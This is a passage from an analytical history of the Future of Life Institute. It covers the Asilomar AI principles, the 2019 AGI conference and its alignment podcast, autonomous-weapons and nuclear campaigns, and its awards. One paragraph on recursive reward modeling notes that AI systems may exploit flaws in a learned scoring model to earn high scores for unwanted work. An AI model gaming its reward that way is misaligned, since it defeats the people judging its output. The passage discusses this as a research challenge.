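FLI worked with Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, on a measure supporting the principles, and Jessica Cussins testified for FLI at a State Senate committee hearing in August 2018. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) shows that the measure had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly on June 25 and the Senate on August 30. FLI called it a "new law" in its 2018 report and its December 2018 newsletter.

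ACR stands for Assembly Concurrent Resolution. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a concurrent resolution as a measure that needs approval from both houses but not the governor's signature, usually about the legislature's internal business. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* adds that a California resolution lacks the force of law. ACR 215 has only two operative clauses. In the first, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The second directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley.

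FLI's announcement at the time, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), was closer to the truth, as it added the Legislature to the list of endorsers. A unanimous endorsement was still a success for a small nonprofit, and FLI's part in it is better documented than most of its claims of influence. But the endorsement was not binding, and the lack of opposition may partly reflect how little was at stake.

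In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution. The committee's analysis noted that the principles "are not legally binding" and found them as relevant as in 2017. No organization, including FLI, registered support or opposition. The Assembly passed the resolution 74 to 0 that August. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) lists its referral to a Senate committee nine days later as the last action.

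### Criticism of the principles

On February 1, 2017, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard argued in the Guardian that it was time for messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI. Maynard had been at Asilomar. FLI's 2017 report links to the article as an example of press coverage but does not mention its argument.

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that the participants seemed to come mainly from academia and industry. *Getting democracy wrong* places the principles in a tradition that began with biotechnology, when biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. People often cite that meeting as a successful way to build expert consensus and contain public controversy, but containing controversy is a doubtful aim if the public has good reason to object. *The Challenge of Value Alignment*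 (2021) cites a broader complaint that, in high-level statements of AI values, experts set the terms of debate and so rule out other visions before anyone else joins in.

The criticism of the process seems mostly right, because the public could only sign the text or decline to. Still, FLI could reply that it never meant the principles to end the discussion. It let the public sign them and commissioned articles on individual principles, which tens of thousands of people read. In December 2017 it also co-organized a workshop on the ethics of value alignment, where Meia Chita-Tegmark wanted participants to ask whose values AI should follow and "who gets excluded". A meeting of experts also makes sense if the aim is to show that experts take a risk seriously.

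Bill Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow. One concerns finding out why an AI system caused harm, and the other explaining judicial decisions. Hibbard thought many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so an explanation after visible harm would come too late. The principle on research culture also mentions transparency, but only among researchers and developers.

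A third objection applies to all such lists. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles or similar statements, and compared them with medical ethics. Doctors have a shared aim, duties to their patients, long-established professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal accountability. AI developers had none of these to the same degree. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep disagreement. Weld and Yampolskiy, for example, both endorsed the capability caution principle but disagreed about what to worry about.

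### The principles in 2025 and 2026

FLI's web page *Asilomar AI Principles* now calls the principles "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". An undated entry by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab also says they still inform discussion of AI safety and governance. The principles were certainly early, but it is harder to show that later lists borrowed from them, and the parts Tegmark was proudest of don't seem to have spread widely. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* reports that AI guidelines tend to converge on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy; superintelligence and recursive self-improvement are not among these shared themes.

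FLI has moved from voluntary principles toward binding rules. The last Asilomar principle accepts the development of superintelligence if it serves widely shared ideals and all of humanity. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Requiring public support partly answers the democratic criticism of 2017. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and rights should not depend on rules a company sets for itself, and asked lawmakers to act. That position is hard to reconcile with relying on companies to follow unenforceable principles.

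### Beneficial AGI 2019

FLI held its next large conference in Puerto Rico in January 2019. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) describes a two-day workshop followed by a conference from January 5 to 7. One session in 2017 had been about whether superintelligence was science or fiction, but in 2019 the organizers made AGI the subject from the start and asked where people wanted it to lead, how to make it safe, and how countries and companies could cooperate.

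The first of these, which FLI called the "destination", was the most unusual. FLI surveyed the participants on long-term goals and built panels around the questions on which they disagreed most:

- Should we build superintelligence?
- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilization strive for?

This nearly reversed the method of 2017, when FLI had looked for statements that 90% of people could accept. Economics now had a single panel, on how people could find income, friends and meaning if AGI made everyone unemployable. Speakers in 2017 had discussed how AI was automating and augmenting work.

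The speakers also changed. Bengio, Russell and Nick Bostrom returned, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis were not on the program. More speakers worked full time on AI safety or governance, including Helen Toner, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage. Four came from Chinese institutions (two from Tencent and one each from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences), compared with one in 2017, Andrew Ng of Baidu. Five of the ten winners of FLI's second grant round also took part. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, among the guests.

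The results of the 2019 conference are much harder to identify than those of 2017. On the last morning, everyone voted electronically to rank a list of action items, but Gronlund's page, which has slides, videos and the schedule, doesn't include the ranking. In the 2018 report, Tegmark called the conference "a great success" and looked forward to launching "many of the initiatives that emerged" from it, but he didn't name any. FLI may have valued the meeting mainly for the contacts people made there, which would leave few written records.

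### The AI Alignment Podcast

FLI also interviewed individual researchers at length on its podcasts. Ariel Conn had hosted a monthly podcast on existential risks since 2016, and in April 2018 Lucas Perry started a second series, the AI Alignment Podcast. Perry treated alignment as a question for ethics and governance as well as computer science. His early guests included the philosophers Peter Singer, William MacAskill and David Pearce, and he also interviewed machine learning researchers.

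The two hosts made 20 episodes in 2018, and FLI counted 83,000 listens, nearly three times the 2017 figure. That is about 4,000 per episode, although some may have been to older episodes. Conn made one a month, so roughly eight of the 20 were Perry's. FLI didn't publish separate audience figures for the two series. The audience was much smaller than that of Tegmark's TED talk, which had 1.2 million views that year, but a long technical interview can be useful even if it reaches only a few of the right people.

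Two of the interviews show how researchers then understood the technical problem. In December 2018 Perry spoke with Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, about inverse reinforcement learning. People make systematic mistakes, which is one of the main difficulties in inferring what they want from what they do. If a man loses a game of chess to his daughter, he may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to let her win.

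An AI system can't work out a person's goals from behavior alone, because it sees what the person does but not how they turn goals into actions. A perfectly rational person behaves exactly like a perfectly irrational one who has the opposite goals and always picks the worst action for achieving them. Someone who follows fixed habits, whatever their goals, could also behave the same way. More observations can't separate these cases, since all of them predict the same actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The system therefore needs assumptions about how people fail to act on their goals, and if these are mistaken it will learn the wrong values. In essays he began publishing in 2018, Shah distinguished the ambitious project of learning everything a person values from the narrower one of learning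 enough to help with a particular task.

Jan Leike of DeepMind, whom Perry interviewed in December 2019, worked on a different approach called recursive reward modeling. He had presented the research agenda behind it at the Puerto Rico workshop that January. It starts from people's judgments of an AI system's behavior instead of their own actions. A person compares pairs of attempts at a task, and a model learns to give each attempt a score r that predicts these choices. A common formula for the probability that the person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

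P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, and 88% of the time with a two-point lead. The system then trains to get high scores, while the person keeps judging new attempts so that the model stays accurate.

This works only if people can tell good results from bad ones. Leike and his colleagues thought judging was often easier than doing, but for some tasks even judging is too hard or too slow. One of their examples was a system that writes novels, since a person can't read thousands of drafts. The recursive step is to train simpler assistants in the same way, for instance to summarize a plot or check the prose, and have them help the person judge the novel. Those assistants can then help train others for harder tasks.

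Mistakes can pass from one level to the next. If each of five levels judged correctly 95% of the time, and no later level caught an earlier error, the final judgment would be free of error only about 77% of the time. Systems may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring model, getting high scores for work that people wouldn't want. Leike and his colleagues listed this among five main challenges in their 2018 paper. Shah saw the difficulty as the ambiguity of behavior as evidence of what people want, while Leike thought people might soon be unable to judge the work they had asked for.

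## The campaigns against weapons and the Future of Life Awards

FLI's longest public campaign has been against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The campaign began in July 2015 with an open letter that FLI organized with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. The later Asilomar principles also include a line against an arms race in these weapons.

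The letter's signatories argued mainly that autonomous weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no scarce materials or large factories. They warned that if one major power built them, others would follow, and copies would soon reach dictators and terrorists. They called such weapons the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow and asked for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2017), more than 20,000 people signed, including thousands of AI researchers.

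Walsh led a second letter in August 2017, with FLI's support. Over 130 leaders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed it, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Some of them might one day be asked to build these weapons. They addressed the letter to the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's new expert group on autonomous weapons was due to first meet on the day the letter came out, but the UN had canceled the meeting because a few states hadn't paid their dues. The signatories implored the states to find a way to protect everyone, but didn't specify what rules they wanted.

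### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film. In it, a salesman shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces and carries a small explosive charge. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists in basic form and that time to stop it is running out.

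The film's main argument is that autonomy turns a small weapon into a weapon of mass destruction. Killing ten thousand people with rifles takes many willing soldiers, because someone has to aim each rifle, but one person could release ten thousand weapons that find their own targets. On this view, it would also be hard to tell who attacked.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticized the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He accepted that people could turn small drones into weapons, but thought the film relied on four doubtful assumptions:

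- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defense.
- Governments would fail to keep the drones away from terrorists.
- Terrorists would be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre emphasized defenses most. He argued that armies were already learning to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

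Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. They thought an arms race would lead to mass production, and that mass-produced weapons would reach the black market as rifles do. They also doubted that defenses could protect whole populations. In their view, a treaty would not stop every homemade drone, but it could keep arms companies from making drones by the million. The Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2018) called this exchange "an interesting debate" and linked only to FLI's side.

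Events since then have partly supported both sides. Ukraine has hung nets over roads to stop drones, much as Scharre suggested, though nets can't cover everyone. The technology has also reached the battlefield, as Russell warned. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (November 2026) reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale. Armies at war have been the main users of military drones, whereas the film was mostly about anonymous killers.

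FLI estimated that the film had 60 million views by the time of its 2017 report and 70 million a year later. Those figures show that the film spread widely, but they don't measure how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

### The KAIST boycott

KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a center for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in early 2018. That April, Walsh organized a boycott with FLI's help. Over 50 researchers from 30 countries refused to work with KAIST until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He made that promise in less than a week, and the researchers ended the boycott.

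FLI wrote that KAIST had "backtracked". Its president said the university had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may have changed KAIST's statements more than its actions. The boycott is still the campaign's best evidence of influence, because the researchers made a specific demand and quickly got the assurance they asked for, mostly thanks to Walsh.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018, FLI asked people to sign a pledge about their own conduct, rather than an open letter asking others to act. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), on the site of a US defense information center, noted that this was the first time those involved had individually promised not to develop the technology.

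The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* commits signers to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. It gives a moral reason, that a machine should never decide to take a human life, and a practical one, that the weapons would destabilize every country. The pledge has no end date, and because it has no inspections or penalties, it binds signers only through their consciences and reputations. The hardest word to apply is "support", which the text doesn't define. For example, it is unclear whether a company that sells a general-purpose AI model to an army is supporting a weapon.

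At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals. By the time of its annual report, the count had risen to 244 organizations and 3,187 individuals. Few more organizations joined after that. Their list had about 260 entries in late 2025, including two duplicates and one that reads "founder".

Google DeepMind was by far the most important organization to sign the pledge. University College London, several national AI societies and many small robotics companies also signed, as did some organizations unlikely to build weapons, such as the Sisters of St. Francis. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Google as a whole did not sign, nor did the large arms makers Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and BAE Systems. Anthropic, founded in 2021, hasn't signed either. Most of the organizations best able to build the weapons are therefore not signatories,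 although some of their researchers signed as individuals.

### Have the signatories kept their word?

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (Data Center Dynamics). Google dropped that wording in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, co-wrote the blog post about the change, which included the line "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). The change didn't break the pledge, but it removed a rule that would have helped Google's staff keep the pledge.

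In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and about 600 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the contract bars AI use in autonomous weapons without human oversight but denies Google any power to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought this left the safeguards with no legal force. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

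This doesn't show that DeepMind has helped build a weapon that chooses its own targets. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Google withdrew that February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. But DeepMind promised not to support weapons that choose their own targets, and Google can now do little to stop a customer on a classified network from using Gemini for one.

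Some of the strongest criticism has come from inside the company. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he didn't think Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory, had used his influence to stop Google's own deal with the Pentagon. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over DeepMind's military contracts.

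Musk's case looks worse. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that SpaceX and xAI had entered a contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, apparently the same one that Google left. The later stages include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasted this with Musk's signatures on the 2017 letter and the pledge. Neither company signed, but Musk himself promised not to take part in developing such weapons. His best defense would be that a person will still approve each attack, but if the swarm picks its own targets after a spoken order, he has broken the pledge.

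### Did FLI influence governments?

FLI claimed some credit for a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. After the pledge, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had invited FLI to a side event at the CCW's August meeting, where Conn gave a statement. FLI wrote that "as a result" the resolution mentioned the pledge and FLI's earlier letters.

The resolution cites all three, so its drafters knew about FLI's work. It is much less clear whether FLI affected the outcome. The Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in February 2014, before FLI launched. Its resolutions also don't bind EU member states.

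FLI's claim that the 2015 letter contributed to the UN's expert group has a similar problem. States held their first informal CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and two more before they set up the formal group in December 2016. The letter may have added some pressure, but the talks were already moving toward a formal group.

In the 2018 report, Tegmark wrote that the CCW effort had "collapsed". "Stalled" would have been more accurate, and it also fits the years since. The states hadn't agreed to negotiate a treaty, but they had agreed to keep meeting, and in 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

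### The UN talks in 2026

Support for new rules has grown. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) counted 26 countries in favor of some type of ban. By November 2026, about 100 wanted legally binding rules, which could be weaker than a ban, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement.

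The CCW's review conference that month was an example of this. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the main points match the news reports.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
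3. On Friday night, supporters of a treaty offered to accept an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text no longer promised anything binding, but it still used the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By 3:30 a.m. the states were left with a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The states have until 2028 to do this, and haven't decided whether the result will be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Tegmark complained to reporters that states had settled for talk "for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively.

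Some observers now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Supporters could probably agree much faster that way, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

### The nuclear campaigns

The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiating a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and FLI then worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) to support the negotiations. More than 3,700 scientists, including 31 Nobel laureates, signed FLI's open letter, which FLI presented at the UN in March 2017. In June, FLI showed the delegates a five-minute video. The treaty passed that July by 122 votes to one, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

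FLI credited ICAN with leading this effort and made only modest claims about its own role. It hoped the treaty would stigmatize large arsenals. The letter showed that many scientists supported a ban, but it came after the vote to negotiate one, so it can't be the reason the talks began.

FLI also campaigned for divestment from companies that produce nuclear weapons. In April 2016 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city council had voted unanimously to divest its $1 billion pension fund from these companies. FLI's *Making a Difference* (2016) listed this as $1 billion "committed to nuclear divestment". But $1 billion was the size of the whole fund. Only the part invested in those companies would move, and FLI didn't report how much that was.

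### The Future of Life Award

In 2017 FLI began giving a $50,000 award to people who had protected humanity without proper recognition at the time. A year later it described the purpose more broadly, as rewarding exceptional measures to safeguard humanity's future. The first two winners, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, had died, so their families accepted the awards. In his 2017 letter, Tegmark listed the "well-publicized award" among FLI's efforts to stigmatize the nuclear arms race.

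Vasili Arkhipov was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba on October 27, 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and was extremely hot inside. It carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. According to FLI, the captain wanted to fire it, but Arkhipov, who had a veto, said no. FLI wrote that he had "single-handedly" prevented a nuclear attack.

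Much of this story comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, who described it decades later. Orlov said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, furiously ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, then consulted both Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calmed down, and decided to surface. In this version, Arkhipov had a part in the decision, but Savitsky made it. Arkhipov's own account, given in 1997, placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft were firing close to it.

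American ships' logs confirm the depth charges and the surfacing, but not what the Soviet officers said to one another. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, compared the officers' recollections in 2005 and found that they disagreed even about their orders for using the torpedo. The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "single-handedly". FLI's 2018 report also wrongly gave the target as "the US", although its 2017 report had correctly described an attack on the ships above.

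Arkhipov may still have deserved the award. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was an even chance Savitsky would have fired without Arkhipov's advice, an even chance that the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons, and an even chance that this would have led to full-scale war. That gives a one in eight chance of a catastrophe that could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Helping to prevent it would be an extraordinary service, even if Maslennikov helped too.

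**Stanislav Petrov** was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center on September 26, 1983, when its satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles. FLI wrote that Petrov ignored the algorithms and followed his "gut instinct", but he later gave good reasons for his judgment. A real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new system.

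FLI was more careful here, and wrote that Petrov had "helped" prevent a nuclear war. Experts disagree about how much he helped. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that no one would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that Soviet leaders would have launched on this alarm. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to respond to a reported attack might well have retaliated. Russia has an interest in making its system sound safe, but even on its account Petrov stopped a false warning from going further at a very tense time.

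Petrov's story suits FLI's case against autonomous weapons, since a person corrected a machine's mistake. Arkhipov's fits it less well, because the danger on B-59 came from a frightened human commander, and other people had to calm him down.

Matthew Meselson, who won in 2019, was alive and already a celebrated molecular biologist, so he fits FLI's broader description of the award better than its original one. FLI honored him as a driving force behind the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons.

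While working for the US arms control agency in 1963, Meselson learned that the army valued biological weapons partly because they were cheap. He thought this was a reason not to develop them, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and would only lose by showing poorer countries how to kill on the same scale for less money. FLI and Russell later made much the same argument about autonomous weapons. Meselson helped organize a petition by about 5,000 scientists, and in 1969 he sent papers to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was by then President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November.

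Meselson's work is much better documented than the events aboard the submarine B-59. He can fairly be called "a driving force," though not the only one. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had pressed for a review of biological weapons, many officers doubted that the weapons were useful, and Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on them.

The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, where they compared the victims' movements with the wind direction on the day of the outbreak and traced the anthrax to a military laboratory.
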